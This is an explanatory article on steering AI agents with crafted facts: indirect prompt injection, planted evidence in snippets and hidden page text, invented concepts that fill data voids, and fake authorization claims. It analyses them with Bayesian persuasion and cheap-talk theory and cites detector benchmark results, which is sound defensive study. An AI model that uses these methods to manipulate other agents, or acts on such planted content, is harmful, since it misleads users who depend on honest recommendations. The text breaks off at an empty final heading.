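# Steering AI agents with crafted facts: information design as an attack on retrieval

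## What does it mean to steer an agent with facts instead of commands?

An AI agent is a language model that searches, uses tools and makes choices for a user. It might compare insurance policies, shortlist job candidates or buy a spare part. It gets most of its information about these from pages it reads during the task, and some of the people who wrote those pages have a stake in its decision. A seller who wants the agent to buy from them can try to slip a command into one of those pages. The seller can also steer the agent without any instructions, using information that is false, true but carefully selected, or about a newly introduced concept. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) calls this second approach an attack by content.

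Economists have long studied this problem between people. A sender chooses what information to show a receiver, who acts on it, and the two want different things. Here the attacker is the sender and the agent is the receiver, and much of the theory also applies to them.

### How an agent reads and acts

An agent works in a loop. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attack detectors for web-browsing agents, describes one turn of the loop as a function. The model takes in the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, an observation of the current page and often a record of its own earlier actions, then outputs one action, such as a click. The action changes the page, the model observes the changed page, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

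Search agents do the same with queries instead of clicks. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which each query returns a ranked list of results, each with an address, a title, a short snippet and, where available, the page text. The agent reads these, searches again if it needs to, then writes a recommendation. The user sees the recommendation and seldom checks the results behind it.

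A few words can be enough to change an agent's report. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) added a twelve-word plug for an invented Mexican restaurant to the search snippet of a Reddit post about eating in Austin. They altered the snippet on its way to the agent, without changing anything on the live web. The agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a report with citations, described the restaurant as highly recommended in its report and cited the post.

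All this retrieved data enters the model's context, the text it works from, alongside the user's request. Nothing in a language model's design forces it to treat the request as instructions and the data only as information. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, and they exploited this to attack real products, including Bing's chat assistant. They used indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the agent is likely to retrieve, so that the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a case in which a user asks for a flat that meets certain criteria, and one listing contains text meant to get it picked regardless of those criteria.

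### Orders and claims

Schlichtkrull sorts attacks on language models by whether the user types the malicious text or the agent finds it while working, and by whether that text contains commands or information.

| | Direct: the user types it | Indirect: the agent retrieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | Classic prompt injection: a user orders the model to play a character without rules | Indirect prompt injection: a recipe page contains an order to send bitcoin to a stranger |
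| Malicious data | Persuasive prompts: a user tells a touching story to extract a forbidden answer | Attack by content: a page promises free flights for life in return for a bitcoin payment |

He then gives two messages that an agent might see while shopping for airline tickets. Both offer a ticket for £100 on the message writer's own website. One also tells the agent to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones. The other promises that anyone who buys there will get 90% of the price back after three days.

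The first is an order that is bad for the user, and the second is an offer. If the offer is true, the ticket costs £10 and a good agent should probably take it. If it is false, the user has paid £100 to a liar and may have missed a better fare. An honest seller and a dishonest one could post the offer in the same words, so a filter that checks only the wording must pass both or block both.

Filters that look for commands are effective against them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model that reads the user's request alongside the retrieved data and deletes imperative sentences that don't belong there. It leaves harmless imperatives alone, such as the items on an emailed to-do list. Averaged over several benchmarks, it cut the success rate of injections from over 40% to about 2% and reduced the protected models' usefulness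 by about 1%. But the refund offer contains no imperative and is about airline tickets, so the filter has nothing to delete.

Liu and colleagues measured how much existing detectors depend on this cue. One of the attacks in their collection lures agents into typing personal details into a planted form field, and its texts come in versions with and without an explicit instruction. Three of the five individual text detectors they tried caught between 92% and 100% of the versions with an instruction, and the other two caught none. All five missed every version without one. These texts are not all false claims in Schlichtkrull's sense, but the results show that the three successful detectors were responding to the instruction. The researchers also rewrote another attack's texts to remove the instructions but keep the intent. The share caught by the best detector, which prompts GPT-4o for a judgment,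 fell from 70% to 36%.

A filter cannot check whether the facts in a message are true. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it, which may or may not be true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, which asserted some prior authorization in only one of them. Two of Meta's injection classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) acknowledges that filters in general have this problem, because detecting a well-developed attack becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to do it.

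Steering with facts and steering with commands overlap. The restaurant plug told diners to choose the place, as adverts do, so grammar alone does not determine what counts as a command. OpenAI also reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, combining a request with false claims of authorization. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind survey of such attacks by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, draws much the same line as Schlichtkrull. It treats "semantic manipulation", which corrupts an agent's reasoning without overt commands, as a separate category, but it too warns that the categories overlap.

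Chen and colleagues came close to a controlled comparison of commands and facts. They hid text in parts of a web page that machines read but human visitors don't see, using the same places for either orders to the agent or invented evidence written in the third person. Across 13 models and 44 questions, orders got the attacker's product recommended in 0.3% of cases and invented evidence in 2.4%. Evidence succeeded seven times as often, but the counts are small (14 against 2), and 8 of the 14 successes came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Recent models have become good at ignoring hidden text of either kind. Visible claims were far more effective when several apparently unrelated results agreed on the attacker's product. The average then rose to about 25%, though the models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 73% for Gemini 3 Flash.

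### A device that may be defective

We need some probability to say when a claim should change an agent's decision. Suppose a user asks an agent whether to buy a certain device. The device is either sound or defective, and this unknown fact is the *state*. The probability the agent gives to the device being sound before reading anything about it is its *prior*, here 0.3. The agent then chooses an *action*, to buy or to decline. *Utility* measures how well the action turns out for the user. It is 1 for a right decision (buying a sound device or declining a defective one) and 0 for a wrong one. The seller wants a sale in either state.

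If the agent's probability that the device is sound is p, buying is right with probability p and declining with probability 1 − p. So the agent should buy when p is at least 0.5 (at exactly 0.5 the two choices are equally good, and by convention it buys). With nothing to read, its p is 0.3, so it declines and is right 70% of the time.

Now a message arrives, say a favorable review. The agent's probability after reading it is the *posterior*, and Bayes' rule gives its size. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

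posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the message if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The prior odds here are 0.3 to 0.7, or 3/7. The agent should buy only if its posterior is at least 0.5, which means odds of at least 1, so it needs a message with a likelihood ratio of at least 7/3, about 2.33.

Suppose an honest reviewer gives a sound device a favorable review with probability 0.8 and a defective one with probability 0.2. A favorable review then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the agent's probability that the device is sound from 0.3 to about 0.63 (posterior odds of 12/7), so the agent should buy. An unfavorable review has a ratio of 1/4 and lowers the probability to about 0.10. A slogan that the seller prints on every box has a ratio of 1, because it appears whether the device is sound or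 defective, so reading it should leave the probability at 0.3.

The ratio depends on the process that produced the message, so the agent can't determine it from the text alone. The same paragraph of praise has a ratio of 4 if an honest reviewer wrote it and 1 if the seller posts it regardless of the device's quality. An attacker who steers the agent through content needs it to act as if the ratio were above 7/3.

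### Four ways to do it

The seller can design a real test that many defective devices will pass, and then publish the result whatever it is. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion. The theory depends on *commitment*, the sender's ability to bind itself in advance to a rule for what it will show in each case.

A cruder method is lying, where the seller makes up the reviews. Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they cost nothing to send and nobody can check them.

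A seller can also steer an agent using only true facts, by selecting which ones it sees. For example, a seller with forty genuine reviews can put the six best where the agent will look. The theory of *disclosure* covers cases like this, where the sender can withhold messages but cannot send false ones. An agent that treats the six reviews as a random sample of the forty commits *selection neglect*.

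The remaining, newer option is to invent a concept. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) describes a listing which states that the product does not contain some made-up thing, along with planted pages that link the made-up thing to harm. A real ingredient would work less well because the model already has beliefs about it, and these can block the attack. The model has no beliefs about a fictitious ingredient, so it searches, and it tends to find the attacker's pages because nobody else has written on the subject. The attack relies on behavior that developers want, namely openness to unfamiliar terms, caution about harm, and readiness to give a clear recommendation. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) covers how a newly coined term leaves a void in search results, which lets the coiner's own pages fill it and rank high. The same effect can occur without malice. Smithsonian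 magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that researchers put out information about a fictitious illness and chatbots began to describe it as real. In these cases the agent has no starting belief like the 0.3 in the device example, and an attacker can provide both the question and the evidence.

### Steered and harmed

An agent is *steered* if the attacker's messages move its choice toward the attacker's goal. It is *harmed* if it then does worse for its user than if it had ignored the messages. An agent can easily be steered without being harmed.

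In the honest reviewer example, the seller could be the one who sent the device in for review. The review would then steer the agent from never buying to buying whenever the review is favorable, which happens 38% of the time. The user gains as well, because the agent's decision is now right 80% of the time instead of 70%. More than a third of the devices it buys are still defective (7 in 19), and a user who receives one may well feel cheated. But harm in this sense depends on how the agent does on average over the cases it could face, so one bad purchase does not establish it.

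Steering can harm the agent if the seller forges reviews. If every device comes with a favorable review and the agent still takes reviews at face value, it always buys and is right 30% of the time. If the seller replaces only a fraction f of the unfavorable reviews with favorable ones, the trusting agent is right with probability 0.8 − 0.5f. It could be right with probability 0.7 by ignoring reviews, so reading them still helps as long as f is below 0.2. The general conditions for harm take more work to establish, but this example shows that an agent's change of mind does not prove a fault.

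Schlichtkrull makes the same point, even though most of the planted documents in his experiment got past most of the models: "Persuadability is a feature, not a bug." An agent has no reason to search if nothing it reads can persuade it. In the device example, such an agent stays at 70% and never gains the ten points an honest reviewer would have added. Likewise, in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's travel refund example, an assistant that disregards every claim of approval will also turn away the employee whose department head did approve.

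Tests have already shown this drawback. No attack in Chen and colleagues' main experiment steered Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in a side test where a recommendation meant installing an add-on, it rejected OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases in which nobody had planted anything. GPT-5.4-mini was almost as hard to steer in the main experiment, with a steering rate of 0.8%. In the side test, it and GPT-5.5 made the opposite error, accepting fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

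## Can evidence steer an agent that knows it was designed?

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a seller can steer an agent even when the agent knows exactly how the seller produced the evidence and draws the right conclusion from it. In the paper's example, a prosecutor investigates a defendant and must by law report the full result to a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The judge wants the right verdict. She knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet she convicts 60% of defendants.

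In the underlying model, the sender picks a rule that sets how likely each message is in each state, and commits to it before learning the state. The receiver sees the rule and then the message, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and takes the action that is best for her. The sender never lies or hides a result, so it influences her only by choosing what the messages can reveal about the state.

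### The seller's best test

Here the seller takes the prosecutor's place and the agent takes the judge's. The seller chooses a test for its device and must publish the result. Its best choice is a test that passes every sound device and 3 in 7 of the defective ones. Out of 100 devices, 30 are sound and pass, 30 are defective and pass, and 40 are defective and fail. After a pass, the agent puts the probability that the device is sound at exactly 0.5, which is just enough for it to buy. After a fail, it knows the device is defective. The agent therefore buys 60 devices, although only 30 are sound.

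| Test | Sound devices that pass | Defective devices that pass | Agent buys | Agent is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 0% | 70% |
| Perfect test | 100% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Honest reviewer from the earlier example | 80% | 20% | 38% | 80% |
| Seller's best test | 100% | 43% (3/7) | 60% | 70% |
| Slightly laxer test | 100% | 50% | 0% | 70% |

A pass on the seller's best test has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 (1 divided by 3/7), the minimum the agent needs before it will buy. Making the test laxer helps the seller until the ratio falls below this minimum, when the agent stops buying altogether. For example, if half of the defective devices pass, the agent assigns a probability of only 0.46 that a device that passes works, so it always declines.

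The agent is right 70% of the time with or without the test, but it makes different mistakes. Without the test it misses 30 sound devices in every 100, and with the test it buys 30 defective ones. The example counts these mistakes as equally bad, so the test steers the agent without harming it. A user who minds a bad purchase more than a missed bargain would want the agent to require a probability above 0.5 that a device is sound, and the seller would then have to offer a stricter test.

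### Why 60% is the limit

No test can do better for the seller, because an agent's posteriors must average out to its prior. To see why, weight each posterior by the probability of the result that leads to it:

P(pass) × P(sound given pass) + P(fail) × P(sound given fail)
= P(sound and pass) + P(sound and fail)
= P(sound)

In the example, the average posterior is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. A test can make the agent more confident in some cases only by making it less confident in others. The agent buys only when its posterior is at least 0.5, so the share of cases in which it buys, multiplied by 0.5, can't exceed 0.3, which limits the share to 60%.

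Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved the converse, that any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some test. The probability that the test gives a particular result in a given state is the posterior for that state after the result, times the overall probability of the result, divided by the prior for the state. For a defective device and a pass, this is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7, the same 3/7 as before. The seller can therefore choose posteriors directly, as long as they average to the prior.

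A graph shows which posteriors the seller should choose. The horizontal axis is the agent's probability that the device is sound, and the vertical axis is the seller's chance of a sale, which is 0 until the probability reaches 0.5 and 1 from there on. Each result of a two-result test gives a posterior, which is a point on the graph. The seller's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between the two points. The best line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1). At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, so the seller's average chance of a sale is 0.6.

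Drawing the best such line for every prior gives the lowest concave curve that is never below the original graph. Economists call this step *concavification*. Here the new curve equals twice the prior up to 0.5 and stays at 1 after that. The seller gains from a test wherever the new curve is above the original graph. At a prior of 0.05 the seller can sell in 10% of cases, and at 0.45 in 90%. From 0.5 upwards the seller gains nothing, because the agent buys without a test.

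More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow found that two conditions together guarantee a gain for the sender. There must be some news that the sender would want the receiver to have, and small changes in the receiver's belief must leave her default choice unchanged. The first is always necessary. The second lets the sender balance good news with bad news that does it no harm. For example, an agent that already declines at 0.3 will still decline at 0, so the seller loses nothing. The second condition holds for almost every prior when the receiver picks from a finite list of actions, as agents do when they buy or decline, or choose one product from a shortlist. By contrast, if an agent spent a share of its budget equal to its probability that the device is sound, no test could change the seller's average revenue, because the average probability is always 0.3.

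### Every outcome that information could produce

Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, extend the theory to several receivers and to receivers who already know something. They first work out every outcome that some information could produce, then ask which one the designer likes best. They replace each message with the action it leads to, so the designer's rule becomes a set of recommendations. The only constraint is *obedience*, meaning that each receiver, knowing the rule, does best by following the recommendation. An outcome that meets this constraint is a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*.

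Let a be the probability that the agent buys the device when it is sound, and b the probability that it buys when the device is defective. Following a recommendation to buy makes sense only if 0.3a is at least 0.7b. If that condition holds, so does the matching condition for a recommendation to decline. The possible outcomes form a triangle whose corners are never buying, buying exactly the sound devices, and the result of the seller's best test, where a = 1 and b = 3/7.

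The agent is right with probability 0.7 + 0.3a − 0.7b. Obedience keeps this at 0.7 or more, so no design can harm an agent that has the right prior, knows the rule and updates correctly. If more than half of the devices an agent buys are defective, one of those three conditions has failed. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly argue that if persuasion systematically harms people, they are probably not fully rational.

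This result doesn't require a single designer. Bergemann and Morris distinguish a literal reading of the theory, in which a real designer chooses the information, from a metaphorical one, in which an analyst uses the theory to find the limits of what any information could bring about. The metaphorical reading suits an agent that reads twenty pages by twenty authors. The agent stays inside the triangle whatever those pages contain, as long as it understands how they came about.

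Bergemann and Morris find that a designer has less power over receivers who have their own information. Suppose the agent can also read the honest reviewer. If the seller keeps its usual test without accounting for the reviewer, the agent buys only when the device passes and the review is favorable. Purchases fall to 30%, and the agent is right 88% of the time.

A seller who expects the review can redesign the test. If the seller must choose the test before seeing the review, the best design gets the agent to buy about 43% of the time. If the seller can read the review first and tailor the test to it, the agent buys 50% of the time. In both cases the agent is right 80% of the time, as it would be with the review alone. So an independent source protects the user even against a seller who plans around it, though the seller gets all the remaining benefit. The second case is the realistic one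 on the web, because sellers can read published reviews too.

### When the agent starts from the wrong belief

So far the seller and the agent have shared a prior, and the prior has been correct. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, drop the first assumption. Their sender and receiver openly disagree about how likely each state is, but agree on how the test works. With two states, both multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio, so the gap between them never closes:

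agent's posterior odds = seller's posterior odds × (agent's prior odds ÷ seller's prior odds)

So each posterior the seller could hold corresponds to exactly one posterior the agent could hold, whatever the test. Alonso and Câmara conclude that disagreement gives the sender no additional ways to persuade. But it changes how often the sender expects each result, and the sender no longer expects the receiver's posteriors to average to her prior.

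This can make steering harmful. Suppose the agent still believes that 30% of devices are sound, but the seller knows that the true figure is 10% and runs the same test as before. About 49% of devices now pass. The agent buys every device that passes, because a pass still raises its belief that the device is sound from 30% to 50%, but only about a fifth of the devices it buys are sound. Its decisions are right 61% of the time, whereas never buying would have been right 90% of the time. The whole loss comes from the agent's wrong prior, since the seller told no lies and the agent updated correctly. An agent that has just encountered an unfamiliar product or an invented ingredient has little to base a prior on.

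Alonso and Câmara show that a sender can gain by informing a receiver who is already too optimistic, in cases with three or more states where the receiver's action depends on an expected value. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician expects about 1.1, while the bureaucrat expects 1.7 and works accordingly, and each knows what the other thinks. She expects that revealing the true benefit would lower his effort. But she can run a pilot that reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. She gives this a 10% chance, and he gives it 40%. If the pilot rules it out, his expectation rises to 1.83, and if the pilot confirms it, his expectation falls to 1.5. By her estimate, his average effort rises to 1.8, because the pilot will probably rule out a possibility that he takes more seriously than she does.

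A sender may also be able to change the receiver's prior. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds *framing* to the theory. A framing is wording that the sender chooses before learning the state, such as a slogan for a whole product line. It carries no evidence about the particular product, but it sets the receiver's prior, which the evidence then updates in the usual way.

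With a fixed test, a tiny shift in the prior can greatly change how often the agent buys. Under the lax test, which half of the defective devices pass, an agent with a prior of 0.33 never buys, but an agent with a prior of one third buys after every pass, which is about 66% of the time. Dütting and colleagues give these figures for the courtroom (their text swaps guilty and innocent, but the numbers fit this kind of test). In the device example, where 30% are sound, wording that raises the agent's starting belief from 0.3 to one third would raise purchases from 0 to 65%. The agent would then be right 65% of the time, 5 points less than if it had ignored the seller.

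These jumps make the best framing for a fixed test hard to find. Dütting and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. If the sender can design the framing and the test together, the jumps disappear. Small errors in predicting the receiver's reaction then make the sender's result only slightly worse.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 write slogans and product descriptions for a fictional outdoor clothing brand. A language model estimated what customers would believe after reading each one, a solver computed the best discount policy for those beliefs, and the writing model revised its text using the resulting score. Both models improved on their starting text, which came from a real brand. The researchers also compared the models' estimates for the starting text with the answers of 55 people. GPT-5.2's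 estimates were very close, and Claude's ranked the four product types in the same order as people did.

An attacker has an easier job when the target is an AI agent rather than a person. Dütting and colleagues note that when a language model makes the decision, the sender can query that model, which makes the estimate of how it will respond essentially exact. A seller can try a hundred wordings on a copy of the agent before choosing one, which isn't possible with a human customer.

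### What could bind an attacker?

The 60% result holds only if the seller can't back out of its rule. Bergemann and Morris concede that this assumption "may be problematic in many settings". Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it with cases where it roughly holds. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the accused, and schools and rating agencies commit to a grading rule. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. Soft drink makers hold public taste tests and software makers offer trial versions, so customers see the result for themselves.

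Some of these have close equivalents online. A seller can send its device to a laboratory that publishes every result under a fixed protocol, or list it on a marketplace that shows all reviews. It can also offer a trial that the agent runs itself. A trial binds the seller well, but the seller still chooses what the trial reveals. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the firm's best trial splits customers into those who are sure the product isn't for them and those who are only just willing to buy, and the firm captures the entire benefit of the information.

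An ordinary web page offers no such guarantee, because it shows the agent a message but not the rule that produced it. Suppose a page truthfully reports that a device passed the seller's test. If the seller quietly retests every device that fails, and each run is an independent draw, the share of defective devices that eventually pass rises from 43% to 67%. A pass should then raise the agent's probability that the device is not defective only to 0.39, so the agent should decline to buy. An agent that takes the page at face value buys 77% of the time and makes the right decision 53% of the time, so it is harmed even though every published result is genuine.

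If nothing binds the seller, it will report a pass for every device. A correct agent expects this, so it ignores the report and never buys. The chance of a sale falls from 60% to zero because the seller can no longer prove that it would have admitted a failure. A seller who follows its rule only some of the time falls in between. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed more generally that, against a rational receiver, a sender without commitment never does better than one with it. So no communication with a correct agent, including lying, can succeed more than 60% of the time. An anonymous attacker who steers agents more often than that must be relying on their mistakes.

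One such mistake is to believe an attacker's claim that it is committed to a rule. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied language models that persuade by describing how honest they are, although no rule binds them. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance they are lying about it. The receiving model then treats the stated odds as a real rule and updates on them. In one set-up, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as persuader, receivers accepted 98% of such offers when the message spelled out the calculation, compared with 58% for ordinary persuasion.

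He and colleagues present this as a way around an unrealistic assumption, but for an agent it is a weakness. A dishonest seller can state the same percentages as an honest one, so stating them is no evidence of how the seller behaves. The receivers did some checking. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.2 on both sides, acceptance fell from 80% to 56% when the arithmetic in the message was wrong, but only to 75% when it was correct and irrelevant to the decision. Much of the message's effect seems to have come from looking like a calculation, and He and colleagues interpret the result in roughly the same way. Very small models tended to accept regardless of the argument.

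The agent's side can commit too. *Information Bargaining* (2025) argues that the sender's advantage comes partly from moving first, not only from what it knows, and that receivers can set rules of their own. In a footnote, Kamenica and Gentzkow describe an extreme case in which the receiver can force the sender to reveal everything by binding herself to take the sender's least favorite action whenever any doubt remains. If an agent buys only after a perfect test, the seller would do best to provide one and sell 30 devices in 100. A company that runs millions of copies of one agent could make such a policy credible more easily than a single shopper. The policy backfires if no perfect test exists, because the agent then never buys.

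### Do language models behave like the receivers in the theory?

The theory assumes a receiver who updates its beliefs perfectly. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how close models come to this, using trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The researchers split each trial into pieces of evidence and showed these to a model in three rounds, starting with the items that favored one side, either the prosecution or the defense. The model, playing the court, saw descriptions of the evidence but no figures for its strength, so it had to judge the likelihood ratios itself, as a web agent must.

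Large models adjusted their stated probabilities in the right direction, and the order of the evidence affected them only partly. In trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, Cheng and colleagues could compute the probabilities that Bayes' rule implied. The large models' stated probabilities correlated moderately with the computed ones, and the small models' correlated less. Moderate correlation offers little assurance here, because the seller's best test leaves the agent exactly at its threshold for buying, where a small error in the seller's favor turns every marginal case into a purchase.

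*Information Bargaining* used a stricter test. It gave five models 62 persuasion problems with known solutions and kept only the two models whose answers correlated highly with theory, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models. Newer models probably do better on such problems, but these problems state the prior and the rule, which makes them much easier than a web page that states neither.

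Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used language models as both sender and receiver. The sender tried to raise the receiver's support for a debatable claim, measured on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The best sender, DeepSeek-R1, moved Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Reinforcement learning that rewarded successful persuasion helped weak senders, raising a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's result over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The improvement largely carried over to receivers that the model had not trained against.

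The effect depended more on the receiving model than on the sending one. One message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama-3.1-8B. Different starting beliefs could explain part of this, but a gap that large suggests the two models weigh the same arguments very differently. Both receivers are small and old by current standards, so the absolute numbers are weak evidence about today's agents.

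Cheng and You also examined how the sender's gain varies with the receiver's prior. In theory, a sender gains most at intermediate priors, because a hostile receiver is too far from changing her mind and a friendly one already does what the sender wants. In the device example, the gain climbs steadily to its peak just below 0.5 and then drops to zero. Cheng and You report that their results closely mirror this prediction, but they describe larger gains at "medium to high" prior confidence, which supports the prediction better for low priors than for high ones. A seven-point scale may obscure the predicted drop, since a receiver who mildly agrees can still be moved to strong agreement, whereas the receiver in the device example can only buy or not buy.

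Their experiment also leaves out commitment. In the training set-up, the sender sees the true state in its prompt before it writes, and it isn't bound by a rule it chose beforehand. The claims are matters of opinion, so no fact can show whether a receiver ended up worse off. The gains therefore measure how well models argue when they can write anything, as someone posting on the open web can.

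## What can an attacker achieve by lying?

An attacker who can't commit to a rule can still post that a device is sound. How much weight the agent should give that claim depends on who else might have written it. The agent should give it little or no weight if it knows a seller wrote it, but on a site where most writers are honest, the seller can sell as many devices with the claim as with its best test.

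### Why cheap talk turns vague

The standard model of cheap talk comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Unlike in Bayesian persuasion, the sender knows the state when it chooses what to say. Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, in which each side does the best it can given how the other behaves, so the receiver already allows for the sender's motives. They found that the sender always ends up being vague. It divides the range of possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval the true state is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

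Suppose a storage provider can see how much space a user will need next year, and the user's agent can't. The need, x, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 terabyte. The agent aims to buy exactly x. The provider wants it to buy x + b but no more, because users who overpay by a lot cancel. We call b the provider's *bias*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount bought and its ideal amount.

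If the agent believed every figure, the provider would report x + b. An agent that expected this would subtract b, so the provider would add 2b, and so on. Exact figures can't survive this, but vague ones can. Say the provider reports only "low" or "high", and the agent buys the midpoint of the interval it hears. When the user's need is exactly on the boundary, the provider must be indifferent between the two purchases, so its ideal has to be halfway between them. It follows that each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, the lengths add up to 1 only if

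length of the lowest interval = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) ÷ N

and this has to be positive. The largest N that keeps it positive is the most the provider can convey. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the maximum as seven intervals for a bias of 0.01, four for 0.04, three for 0.08 and two for 0.12.

At a bias of 0.12, the lowest interval has length (1 − 0.48) ÷ 2 = 0.26. "Low" means a need below 0.26 terabytes, and the agent buys 0.13. "High" means a need above that, and the agent buys 0.63. For a user who needs exactly 0.26, the provider would like to sell 0.38, which is equally far from both purchases. A third interval would require the lowest one to have a negative length. Once the bias reaches 0.25, two intervals are also impossible, and the agent does best to ignore the provider.

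The "low" message is the more precise of the two because the provider has less to gain from sending it falsely. Both sides lose from the vagueness. With a bias of 0.12, the agent's average loss is 0.035, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing and zero if it hears the truth. The provider's average loss is 0.050, but it would be 0.014 if the provider could commit to telling the truth.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also put language models in the sender's role. Eight models saw the true state, the bias and the payoff rule, and sent nearly 40,000 messages in total. By default, they reported the state plus the bias instead of an interval. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling them to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval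 in 84% to 99% of its messages, so at least one model could produce the vague answer when prompted.

A constant exaggeration gains the sender nothing if the receiver can subtract it. The receiver in this experiment was a statistical program fitted to other messages from the same model, each paired with the true state. An agent that meets a seller for the first time has no such record, so it can't estimate how much to subtract.

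### A seller who always wants a sale

The device seller has less credibility than the storage provider because it wants the same thing in every state. If a message won sales, the seller would send it for every device, so a correct agent ignores everything the seller says, as it did when nothing bound the seller to its test. The economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that work on cheap talk has tended to leave out senders like this, since they can't communicate when their information has only one dimension.

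With more dimensions, an attacker may be honest about some questions. For example, a shop that earns the same on two devices has no reason to lie about which is better, but it will still lie about whether either is worth buying.

### Lies among honest pages

Agents seldom know when they are reading the seller's own words. Suppose an agent reads one page about the device. A share *a* of such pages comes from liars, who call every device sound. The rest come from honest writers, who know the truth and report it. The agent knows *a* but can't tell whether a liar wrote its page.

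If the device is sound, the page will certainly call it sound. If it is defective, the page will do so only if a liar wrote it, which has probability a. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/a, and the posterior is

P(sound given the message "sound") = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7a)

This is at least 0.5 when 0.7a is at most 0.3, so the agent buys when a is at most 3/7, or about 43%.

| Share of liars | Belief after reading "sound" | Agent buys | Agent is right |
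|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 30% | 100% |
| 20% | 0.68 | 44% | 86% |
| 43% (3/7) | 0.50 | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0% | 70% |

At 3/7, liars write the pages for three in seven defective devices. The best test the seller could commit to passed the same share, so the agent faces the same odds and again buys 60% of the time. The seller no longer has to commit to admitting failures, because the honest writers report them.

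Every agent that reads a liar's page buys, as long as the liars' share is no more than 3/7. The 60% limit is lower because it averages over all the pages an agent might have read, including honest ones that report a defect. Experimenters usually count successes only on pages where they planted a lie. An agent that reasons correctly and has good reason to think lies are rare would fall for nearly all of those lies, so a 90% success rate on planted pages doesn't by itself show that an agent reasons badly.

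Above 3/7, sales drop to zero because the agent declines to buy whatever it reads, even on honest pages. A single seller who controlled all the lies would stop just short of this point. Many sellers who each post fake praise for their own devices have no reason to stop, and together they can make a review site useless.

The 3/7 threshold assumes that honest writers never make mistakes. If they err as often as the reviewer in the earlier example, the threshold falls to 1/5. Reading more pages helps if different people wrote them. Two independent pages that both call the device sound have a likelihood ratio of 1/a², so the agent should buy if fewer than about 65% of pages come from liars. If one attacker wrote both pages, the second gives the agent no further evidence.

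Economists have long studied how honest senders can help dishonest ones deceive. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, describe a model by Benabou and Laroque in which some senders always report what they know, which lets dishonest senders manipulate receivers with misleading announcements. In a model by Sobel, a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's tells the truth in early rounds to build credibility, then uses it to deceive the receiver in later ones. An account with years of accurate product reviews could deceive an agent that weighs a source's track record in the same way. The agent in the device example knows the share of liars, but an agent that underestimates that share can end up worse off than if it had read nothing.

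### Costly lies and credulous readers

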